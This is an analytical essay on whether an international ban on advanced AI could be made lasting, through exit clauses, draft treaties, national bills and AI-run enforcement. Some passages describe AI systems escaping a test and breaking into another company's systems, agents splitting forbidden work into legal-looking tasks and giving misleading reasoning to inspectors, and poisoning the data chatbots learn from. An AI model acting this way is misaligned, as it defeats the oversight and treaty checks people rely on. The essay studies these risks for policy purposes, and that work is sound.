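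Exit clauses are also supposed to reduce cheating, since a state that wants to break the rules can leave openly. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia could have left the INF Treaty, but both apparently preferred to cheat. Cheating makes sense for a government that wants its rivals to keep obeying the rules. A country secretly training a superintelligence would have the same reason to stay in an AI ban for as long as possible.

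Whether a ban lasts may depend more on what states want from the technology than on how the treaty is written. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces whom Rodgers and Williams interviewed, says limits on plutonium production succeeded because neither side needed any more. The landmine ban also held while its European members felt safe. A country is unlikely to feel it has enough intelligence, so an AI ban would have to depend on fear of the technology or of the other members.

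The paradox looks different for a ban that is meant to last for centuries. Suppose ten states are able to build advanced AI, and a ban works only if all ten join and stay. With no exit clause, each has an 80% chance of joining and a 0.1% chance a year of breaking away illegally. With an easy exit, each has a 98% chance of joining and a 0.5% chance a year of leaving. If the states decide independently, the chance that all ten join and are still members after T years is

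j^10 × (1 − h)^(10T)

where j is each state's chance of joining and h its yearly chance of going.

| Design | All ten join | All still members after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 11% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Easy exit | 82% | 30% | 7% | 0.5% |

On these invented figures, the exit clause helps greatly for the first few decades but is a handicap after about fifty years. Founders who wanted a twenty-year pause should therefore include one. If they wanted AI gone for good, they would have to leave it out and accept a high risk of getting no treaty at all.

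States might do better by tightening a treaty's terms later. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to make it indefinite only after it had been in force for 25 years. An AI ban could similarly begin with a fixed term and an easy way to withdraw, and its members could give up the right to withdraw once they had learned to trust the inspections. But every member would have to agree to this, and those that refused would probably be the ones the others most wanted to bind.

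### Could a ban on AI become a peremptory norm?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a state that leaves must still obey any of the treaty's rules that have become customary law. A state is usually exempt from a customary rule if it objected persistently while the rule was forming.

No state can opt out of a peremptory norm. The Vienna Convention defines this as a norm that the international community of states as a whole accepts as one from which "no derogation is permitted". A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, and if a new one emerges, existing treaties that conflict with it end. Two countries could not lawfully agree to trade slaves, for example. If reactivating advanced AI violated a peremptory norm, no state could make it legal by leaving a treaty or by signing a new one with its allies.

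In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, set out how to identify these norms. A rule must first be part of general international law, usually as custom. A "very large and representative majority" of states must then accept that it allows no exceptions. Evidence of this acceptance can include constitutions, laws, court decisions and diplomatic statements. The commission's list of examples includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, torture and apartheid.

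An AI ban is a long way from qualifying. Governments would first have to prohibit advanced AI almost everywhere and actually stop using it, whereas the leading powers are now building as much of it as they can. They would then have to agree that not even a war of survival could justify bringing it back. A few holdouts could not block the norm, but if the United States, China and their allies all held out, it would be hard to call the remaining majority representative.

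Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. In 1996, half a century after Hiroshima, the International Court of Justice found that neither customary nor treaty law comprehensively banned even their use. A peremptory norm against possessing a technology would go further than a ban on using it. The norms on the commission's list mostly forbid acts that harm people directly and that almost anyone can recognise. People would find it hard to feel the same horror at a training run of 10^24 FLOP when a smaller one was legal. A narrower rule, such as a ban on deliberately building AI that people could not shut down, might have a better chance, but it would allow much advanced AI.

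Even a peremptory norm would not be strictly permanent, because states can replace it with a later norm of the same standing. That would require about as much agreement as creating the first one, so the norm would be much harder to escape legally than any treaty with an exit clause. But governments still torture prisoners and invade their neighbours, although peremptory norms prohibit both, and they usually deny it or call it something else. A government that wanted its AI back could break a norm against advanced AI in the same way.

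## How would proposed AI treaties prevent exit and reactivation?

Most arms control treaties let a member leave at short notice and keep whatever it owns. The most detailed proposals for an AI treaty also let states leave, but only after giving up the means to build advanced AI.

The fullest example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared in 2025 on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters offer it as an illustration, admit that they don't know much international law, and call its numbers best guesses. Scher and colleagues released a revised version of the treaty that November.

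### A halt that leaves AI running

Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, supervise those above 10^22 FLOP and monitor any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s. They also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, so governments could not stop people from running them. They could try to stop anyone from using enough chips to improve them substantially.

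Neither version requires members to delete existing model weights, and factories could keep making AI chips under inspection. The treaty would halt AI more than dismantle it, which makes it easier to accept but also easier to break. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with working chips might build superintelligence before anyone could intervene, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole industry might need a decade or more. They accept this risk to keep the benefits of existing models.

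The compromise works only while existing models are safe to run. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require more intrusive inspections. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A treaty that left today's frontier models running might need controls on their use from the start.

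### How inspectors would check

Each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, move it to a declared site, and give the treaty's agency a list of the chips. The government would then have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified that they were destroyed.

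The limit of 16 H100s is consistent with the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where supervision begins, and two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins. Someone with a hidden set could therefore reach the supervised range quickly but would need years to reach the banned one.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. To find the smallest groups of chips, governments would have to rely on sales records, police investigations and informers.

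A government could also try to hide a large project by scattering its chips across many sites. The chips would work together less well than chips in one data centre because connections between sites are much slower, but better methods could narrow the gap. If the gap closed entirely, a thousand hidden sets of 16 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 18 hours. Both versions therefore restrict research on training across scattered or ordinary consumer hardware.

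At the declared sites, inspectors would have to tell whether chips were running an old model or training a new one. Large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data, so the agency could limit the speed of the connections between them. It could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work on its own chips to check that the results matched. If these checks were not convincing, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually be able to report on their own use, but cite an estimate that versions able to resist secret tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop.

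Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. They would also interview AI researchers and might keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible, though unpleasant for the researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Treaty members would have to offer asylum to anyone who exposed a secret project.

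The treaty proposed by *If Anyone Builds It* would give a country 24 hours to let inspectors into a site the agency suspected. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year, unless the agency's council voted to allow more. A country could not empty a large data centre in a day, but it might be able to wipe evidence from a small one.

### What a departing state would lose

The treaty would have no expiry date, so a state could not wait for it to end. A member could leave under the usual clause about "extraordinary events", but would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to help inspectors make sure it could no longer train or run models above the treaty's limits.

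A country that left the treaty would have to send its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips to approved custody abroad, or permanently disable them. Advanced chips include any made with 28-nanometre technology, which reached the market around 2011, or anything newer. The country could therefore lose the factories that make chips for its phones and many of its cars, as well as those that make AI chips. Members could keep running their old models, so the treaty would dismantle AI only in the countries that left it.

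Scher and colleagues could not readily find any past treaty with exit terms this demanding. North Korea, for example, kept its reactor when it left the NPT. The clause cannot force a state to hand over its chips, and a state leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse. But the clause can help other states distinguish such a state from harmless ones. A government leaving because of the cost of inspections could prove it by giving up its chips, while a refusal would alert other states up to a year before the exit took effect.

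The other members could then take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from hacking and seizing chips to bombing data centres. They could take these actions against any state, including one that had left the treaty, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions. They would also have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and the council would review each attack.

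Members would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression and not to retaliate. However, the state under attack would probably be one that had left the treaty and was no longer bound by that promise. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the NPT, as a precedent for acting against a former member. But the Security Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, which North Korea had not left.

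Scher and colleagues also suggest measures that would work even if the departing state refused to cooperate. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Neither version of the treaty requires these measures, which would also let a rival shut down a country's AI during an unrelated dispute.

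### Who could lift the ban

The website version has a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no vetoes. Amending the treaty requires every member's acceptance. If the council recommends an amendment, members that don't object within 90 days are counted as accepting it, but a single objection still blocks the amendment.

Letting any one member block an amendment makes reckless changes unlikely, but it could also keep a ban in place after it was no longer needed. Suppose researchers had shown that superintelligence was safe, and each of 100 members had a 2% chance of objecting to an amendment that lifted the ban. If they decided independently, the amendment would have a 13% chance of passing (0.98^100).

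The numerical limits are much easier to change. The agency's staff can propose a new training limit, and the council can approve it by a majority of the members present. A meeting needs only ten members, so six votes could raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Exempting a single safe activity, such as training models for self-driving cars, would require a larger majority of two-thirds. Changing an article's basic purpose would still require an amendment, but members could disagree about how high the limit would have to go to count as such a change.

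Scher and colleagues replace this council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. The two governments could amend any part of the treaty by agreement, so either could veto a change to the limits. Suppose they decided independently. Even if each had a 20% chance of refusing to lift an unnecessary ban, there would be a 64% chance that both agreed to lift it. If each had a 10% chance of wanting to lift the ban while AI was still dangerous, there would be only a 1% chance that both did. But their decisions might not be independent, since each might want to resume AI development because it thought the other was about to.

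Supervision is also stricter in the later version. Under the website version, a state can start a supervised training run if the agency has not replied within 30 days. Under the later one, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

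Other countries would have to accept rules that two governments could change without them. Scher and colleagues reply that those two governments already have most of the power over AI, and that the council could admit more members. Each new member would also have a veto, which would make the ban harder to weaken or lift.

### When leaving pays

Suppose a state would gain 100 by building superintelligence first and lose 50 if others stopped it. It also pays 10 for leaving the treaty, whether or not it succeeds. Staying is worth 0. If p is its chance of success, leaving is worth

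100p − 50(1 − p) − 10 = 150p − 60

The state therefore gains by leaving if p is above 0.4. More generally, if G is the gain from success, L the loss from being stopped and C the cost of leaving, leaving pays when

p > (L + C) / (G + L)

The treaty's clauses work by changing these numbers. The figures below are invented, but they show which clause affects what.

| Clause | What it changes | Leaving pays if the chance of success is above |
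|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing | 40% |
| An expiry date instead of unlimited duration | Cost of leaving falls from 10 to 0 for a state that waits | 33% |
| 12 months' notice | Chance of success falls, because others have time to prepare | 40% |
| Surrender of chips and factories | Cost of leaving rises from 10 to 40, and chance of success falls | 60% |
| Force against former members | Loss from being stopped rises from 50 to 200, and chance of success falls | 70% |
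| Surrender and force together | Both of these changes | 80% |

Surrendering the chips probably matters mainly because it lowers p, the chance of success. A state that kept its data centres might have a 50% chance, so leaving would be worth 15 at the original costs. If it had to start again without chips or factories while hostile governments watched, its chance might be 5%, and leaving would be worth −52.5.

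A state could also stay in the treaty and cheat, which avoids the losses that come with leaving. At the original figures, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three, so inspectors would need at least a two-in-three chance of catching a capable state in time to deter it. If being caught meant a loss of 200 instead of 50, a one-in-three chance would be enough. Harsh exit terms don't discourage cheating, and may encourage it by making open withdrawal less attractive.

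None of the clauses reduces the gain of 100, which could fall only if governments changed what they believe about superintelligence. A government that was sure building superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders, would never want to build it, even if it could leave the treaty without penalty and nobody tried to stop it.

Much less certainty might be enough. Suppose success has a chance k of killing everyone, which the government counts as a loss of 1,000, and otherwise brings the usual gain of 100. Success is then worth

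100(1 − k) − 1,000k = 100 − 1,100k

Under the original assumptions, adding a 2% chance of extinction raises the break-even chance of success from 40% to 47%, and adding a 5% chance raises it to 63%. If the chance of extinction is above about 8%, the government would stay in the treaty even if it was certain of building superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. By this calculation, a government that believed those experts would stay in the treaty even without its threats.

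Fear of rivals, by contrast, makes a government more likely to leave. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will build superintelligence first, and values that outcome at −100, staying is worth −30 instead of 0. If leaving would avoid that loss, the government would leave whenever its own chance of success was above 20%. One departure could therefore set off others, even among governments that had been content with the treaty.

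### Duration and exit in other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, has a much weaker exit clause. It also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but a state could leave after six months and would only have to explain its reasons, without surrendering anything. The treaty has no expiry date, but a new international agency could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely.

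Miotti's treaty goes further than the later ones by prohibiting members from possessing or using models above the limit, as well as developing them. Today, it would require members to give up many existing models. A member that then left could train new ones as soon as the six months were over, if it still had its chips.

The public statement of October 2025 is not a treaty, so it has no exit clause. It also has no end date, only the conditions of scientific consensus and public support. Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for their own treaty, including several years of successful alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment or concentrated power before they allowed AI development to resume. Each extra condition would make a premature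 restart less likely but would also increase the chance of a very long ban.

In September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The bill has no expiry date and sets a maximum sentence of life in prison. After a conviction, courts would have to order the destruction of any model weights, backups and hardware involved, unless investigators needed them as evidence. The government would also have to seek a worldwide treaty with inspections and ways of persuading other countries to join, but the bill does not specify what should happen if a country wants to leave.

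More than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government thought it was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Parliament scheduled a debate for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

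The temporary pause in the American bill covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of the new federal department would adjust this limit every year, and the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president could therefore end the pause by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

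The bill's new department could order companies to disable dangerous systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says it would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. The summary does not specify exit terms for those agreements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that both versions of the bill were still in committee in late 2026 and that Sanders planned to revive it when a new Congress met in January.

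| Proposal | Duration | How the ban could end | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It (2025) | Unlimited | Every member accepts an amendment | 12 months' notice; surrender of chips and factories; force still allowed |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Unlimited | The United States and China agree | The same |
| Miotti (2023) | No end date | A new agency finds compelling evidence of safety | Six months' notice and a statement of reasons |
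| Public statement (2025) | Until its conditions are met | Scientific consensus and public support | Not covered |
| British bill (2026) | No end date | Parliament repeals it | Not covered for the planned treaty |
| American bill (2026) | Permanent ban; temporary pause | Congress repeals the ban; the pause ends when the new department is ready | Not covered for the planned agreements |

### Great powers and the risk of war

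The exit clauses would be weakest against the countries that matter most, the United States and China. If the United States withdrew from the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, it would have to either disable its chips or send them to a place the council approved, which would require China's agreement. It is hard to imagine an American president doing either. Because the council decides by consensus, the text also seems to let either country block a ruling that it had broken the treaty.

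Each member could still act on its own evidence, because it does not need the council's permission to use force. But bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. If a great power thought nobody would dare attack it, and so expected to lose only 10 if others tried to stop it, leaving the treaty would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 18%.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for using force, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. These cases show that powerful countries sometimes attack weaker ones to stop a weapons programme. The threat of such an attack may be enough to deter a small state from leaving an AI treaty, but the cases give little evidence of what would deter China or the United States.

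Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary writing for the defence think tank RUSI, argues that great powers would have their own reasons to comply, because no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control and that could strip every government of its power. But a government could accept this principle and still build superintelligence if it trusted its own engineers to control it.

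Using force could also start a war by mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that members attack a site that turns out to be harmless, and a 10% chance that such an attack leads to a major war. The chance of at least one such war over 50 years is about 5%. The treaty gives some protection by requiring a state accused of cheating to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but a government that thought superintelligence was days away might not wait.

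The website's drafters accept the danger because they think one country creating superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Attacking countries that have not attacked anyone is much harder to justify if superintelligence is less dangerous than that, or if inspectors would often be wrong.

### Defining what is banned

A treaty that can lead to air strikes needs a clear test for violations, but the proposals define superintelligence in quite different ways.

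| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It and Scher and colleagues | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| Miotti | AI that outperforms humans in most or all areas |
| British bill | AI able to seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| American bill, in its sponsors' summary | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |

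The American definition may have changed. The Standard describes the bill as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields, which would leave out systems that only match them.

Any of these definitions would be hard to apply in time. Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The two treaty drafts avoid the problem by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count operations. But the presumption covers many harmless models and could miss a dangerous one trained very efficiently.

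The British bill also restricts what it calls precursor skills, which serve as warning signs. These include the ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people, obtain large amounts of money or develop dangerous weapons without meaningful human direction. Testers can measure some of these skills before a system is able to take over a country. But useful models have some of them too. A system that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, so ministers would often have to decide how much skill to allow.

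### Keeping the limits up to date

Counting training operations works only while dangerous models need many of them. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take less than 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years, and less than 10^22 after about eight and a half. Anyone could then train such a model without telling the inspectors, unless the agency had lowered its limits.

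The limit on chips would have to fall as well. If it started at 16 H100s and fell by two-thirds every year, it would drop below one H100 after two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

A lasting halt therefore depends on stopping research. If the ban on research slowed progress to a threefold improvement every decade, the fall from 10^26 to 10^22 would take about 84 years instead of eight and a half. But secret research is hard to detect, and progress can be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery of that size could make the treaty's limits far too high before inspectors knew about it.

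## Could AI systems enforce a ban on AI?

People enforcing a ban on advanced AI would hear every argument for lifting it and could be persuaded. An AI system could be built to ignore those arguments, which may make advanced AI the strongest commitment device anyone has described. But a full dismantlement would leave no advanced AI to enforce the ban, so it would have to be enforced by weaker means. Keeping some advanced AI as an enforcer would make the dismantlement incomplete.

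### How AI could make promises binding

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two countries with automated armies. They could build a treaty's terms into both armies so that neither would obey an order to break it, and each country could check that the other had done this. Or they could use "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce the agreement against both sides. Two governments can agree to end an ordinary treaty they regret, but the bots could go on enforcing theirs indefinitely, even if both governments wanted to end it.

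A country could also use AI to make a threat that it could not withdraw. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example is a promise to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction even if doing so would hurt the country itself. Human leaders struggle to make such threats believable because they might back down. Suppose a state would gain 100 by building forbidden AI but lose 200 if its rivals bombed the project. The threat would deter the state only if it put the chance of an attack above one in three. It might put that chance at 20% if human leaders had to give the order, but at nearly 100% if an AI controlled the attack and nobody could stop it.

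The machine would attack just as surely if it mistook a hospital's computers for a secret AI project. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments can leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high, and can make extortion and brinkmanship easier. For instance, a government could order an AI system to start building superintelligence unless other countries paid, then destroy its ability to cancel the order.

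Other governments would also have to believe that the enforcing AI worked as promised. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The strongest option would be to build every AI system to refuse to help with such a threat. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would also need to know that no secret systems existed.

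Even a system that kept the promise might help build a successor that didn't. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard, and dangerous if it worked, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents. The same technique could also lock in malicious principles.

### AI that obeys treaties

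The lawyers Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a more modest version in *Treaty-Following AI*. Governments would use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty clauses that might apply, consider their plausible meanings, and check any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse the task if the risk was too high.

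Under a treaty such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which leaves existing models running, these agents would refuse to help train a forbidden model. A government could still use human engineers, or agents without this restriction. But the restriction could matter a great deal if governments came to rely on AI for most of their work. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders out of conscience or fear of prison or disgrace. An AI agent designed only to do what its user intends would have none of these motives, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. It would also be less likely to tell a journalist about the order. With such agents, a secret AI project that once needed hundreds of people, any of whom might expose it, could need only a few.

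Maas and Olasunkanmi think their approach could make some promises "nearly irrevocable", but it would bind governments less tightly than treaty bots would. The treaty could have an exit clause, humans would run the tribunal, and each government would still be able to pause its agents.

The agents might also find ways around the treaty. An agent loyal to its government could argue that treaties bind states, not software. A team of agents could divide a forbidden project into tasks that each looked legal. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so inspectors could read a sound legal argument and still be misled. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI system can reflect on legal issues at all.

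Outsiders could tamper with what the agents read. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A government could similarly flood the internet with false evidence that other countries interpreted the AI ban loosely. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest letting agents consult only authenticated records, but think today's agents are too unreliable for the job.

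### One system kept to stop all the others

The most powerful way to enforce a ban would be to keep one advanced AI system and have it stop anyone from building another. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as an example of a rule that an AI-run institution could enforce for millions of years, using stored copies and repeated checks to keep its goals from drifting. A ban on other AI could work the same way. The enforcer might not need to be superintelligent, since nobody else would have a comparable system. It could stop a secret training run within hours and refuse to make an exception for a government that was losing a war.

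Anyone who captured the enforcer would control the only advanced AI in the world. Its engineers could hide instructions in it, or a foreign government could hack it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker control of the army, whereas bombing only destroys it. A more effective enforcer would be more worth stealing, because no other AI would be left to resist whoever stole it.

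A small mistake, such as destroying a weather service's computers, would be harmful but survivable. If the enforcer had the wrong goals, people could permanently lose control of their future, which is probably what the ban was meant to prevent.

How an AI-enforced ban compares with one run by people depends on how likely the enforcer is to go wrong. Suppose the enforcer has a 10% chance of having the wrong goals from the start, and its ban otherwise has a 0.01% chance of failing each year, compared with 1% for a ban run by people. After about 11 years, the AI-enforced ban would be less likely to have failed. But people can sometimes restore a failed ban, and they probably couldn't remove a hostile enforcer. If they restored their own ban in time after three out of every four failures, this would take about 44 years instead. If the enforcer's chance of having the wrong goals were also 50%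 rather than 10%, it would take nearly 290 years.

### Would that be a decision against AI?

Using an AI system to enforce the ban would mean keeping some advanced AI, so the dismantlement would be incomplete. The system would need data centres, a supply of new chips, and either engineers or other AI systems to maintain it. A thief who copied its weights could have advanced AI within days, whereas rebuilding it after a full dismantlement would take years.

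Some supporters of a ban might accept this. If their worry was that dozens of competing developers would eventually build something dangerous, one carefully tested system would be a big improvement. But people who objected to AI holding most of the power would have brought about the future they feared. Even if the enforcer left elections, schools and courts alone, a system that could stop any government from building a data centre could probably stop it from doing almost anything else. It would also have to decide what counted as AI, so it might rule on brain implants, faster chips or a new branch of mathematics.

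The founders would also have to trust the enforcer before they switched it on. If they could show that such a powerful system was safe, they would have solved much of the problem that made them want a ban. Their best reply is that one system with a single purpose and no competitors might be easier to make safe than thousands of commercial ones. This is plausible, but they would get only one attempt, using the kind of technology they had decided was too dangerous to keep.

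### AI used only for inspection

A second arrangement would keep only narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Programs could search satellite images, electricity records and chip sales for signs of a secret project, and people would decide how to respond. Such programs can be small, so a world without advanced AI could still run them.

The harder question is how much the AI systems should watch. The best-known argument for watching nearly everything is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, that technological progress will at some point "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world becomes much better at policing and at global cooperation. In an example quoted in Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If even one person in a million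 wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,000 potential bombers, and punishing them after an attack would not save the cities they had bombed.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom concludes that protection against every danger of this kind would require police able to prevent almost any such act, and global governance able to keep states from defecting even when their vital interests were at stake. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI software checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He sees the hypothesis as a reason for more surveillance, but one that other considerations could outweigh.

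As long as training advanced AI takes thousands of expensive chips, it is far harder than making a bomb from glass and a battery would be. But if the cost of training kept falling during a ban, the case for watching everyone would get stronger over time.

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of constant worldwide surveillance and rejects it as things stand. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that such surveillance could create more of the people it was meant to catch. He names this danger after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but oppressive governments do make enemies. Ćirković would rather map out in advance which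 technologies are dangerous and which discoveries lead to them, so that governments could control a few lines of research instead of watching everybody.

Even very accurate surveillance would produce many false alarms if it covered everyone. Suppose a program watches 8 billion people and wrongly flags one in a million of them each day, which is 8,000 false alarms a day, or about 2.9 million a year. If there were ten real secret projects a year and the program caught them all, only about one alarm in 290,000 would be real. If it watched 100,000 industrial sites instead, with the same error rate, it would raise about 37 false alarms a year. Roughly one alarm in five would then be real, and inspectors could visit every flagged site.

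People may also dislike a rule more when machines enforce it perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues mention traffic laws, which many drivers support but would not want enforced every time. A program that reported every student who experimented with a forbidden algorithm could quickly make an AI ban unpopular.

The main risk of capture comes from the governments that run the system. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI surveillance could help catch bioterrorists and people plotting coups, but could also help an authoritarian government find its critics. Any government could switch off the monitoring in its own territory, although the others would probably notice. Mistakes are easier to correct than under a single enforcer, because somebody can investigate an alarm before anyone sends bombers.

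Automatic enforcement may not need advanced AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states and could enforce agreed rules automatically. This could help address the risk, discussed in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), that states might suddenly abandon an agreement that was only monitored. But the mechanisms could take several years to develop and would not control older chips that lacked them.

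### Human institutions alone

The third arrangement would rely on inspectors, courts, sanctions and armies. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with *If Anyone Builds It*, uses nuclear arms control as a model. Governments built that system one treaty at a time. They agreed to create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the START treaty on American and Soviet arsenals followed in 1991, after nine years of on-and-off talks.

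Human inspectors can find chip factories much more easily than secret research. They would be at a particular disadvantage if a government had already built an advanced AI system in secret, because the government could use it to forge records and plan around inspections, and the inspectors would have no comparable system.

Human institutions are harder to capture all at once than a single AI enforcer, because the leaders of a coup in one country would not gain control of every other country's inspectors. But a powerful state could stop cooperating, and the others might not dare to use force. People also act slowly enough for others to object to their mistakes, which helps when an accusation is false but is a serious weakness when a secret project is weeks from success.

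### An end date or a human override

The founders could try to keep the first arrangement's strength but limit its duration. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* envisages AI institutions that pursue their goals until something external stops them or their goals require them to stop. An enforcer could have instructions to shut down after, say, 100 years. The ban would be just as binding in year 99 as in year one, although governments might spend the last few years preparing to race. The larger problem is that people would have to trust the enforcer to shut down on schedule, and the date would not constrain it if its goals were wrong.

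A human override would let people lift the ban earlier, but the ban would then last only as long as those people wanted. For example, five governments that held the override could end the ban in a day if a crisis frightened all of them.

A compulsory delay would help a ban survive brief panics. Suppose governments panic and vote to lift the ban in 5% of years. If one vote is enough, the ban has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If they have to vote the same way again ten years later, and the two votes are independent, the chance of starting a successful repeal in any given year falls to 0.25%, and the ban has about a 78% chance of lasting a century. Norway's two-parliament rule for amending its constitution works in a similar way without AI. An AI enforcer would guarantee that impatient leaders could not skip the wait, but it would still allow a repeal that people had wanted for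 ten years.

The override would be difficult to design. The enforcer would have to obey authorized people and resist everyone else, including anyone who had stolen their passwords or taken their families hostage. If it obeyed anyone with the correct password, a thief could lift the ban. If it judged for itself whether an order was genuine, it could refuse a real one, and people would no longer have the final say.

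A ten-year wait would also be far too long if the enforcer had started to malfunction. The founders could add an emergency switch that turned it off immediately but left the ban legally in force. Governments that wanted AI back could then use the switch to get around the delay. Destroying all other chips and factories, which would take years to replace, would limit what those governments could do while the enforcer was off, but they could still copy the enforcer.

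## Should a decision to dismantle AI be permanent?

Most people who want to ban superintelligence do not want to ban it forever. A treaty with no exit, or an AI enforcer that nobody could overrule, would go further than many of them want.

### A ban that buys time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want one of the strictest bans proposed, with no expiry date. But Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that both would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

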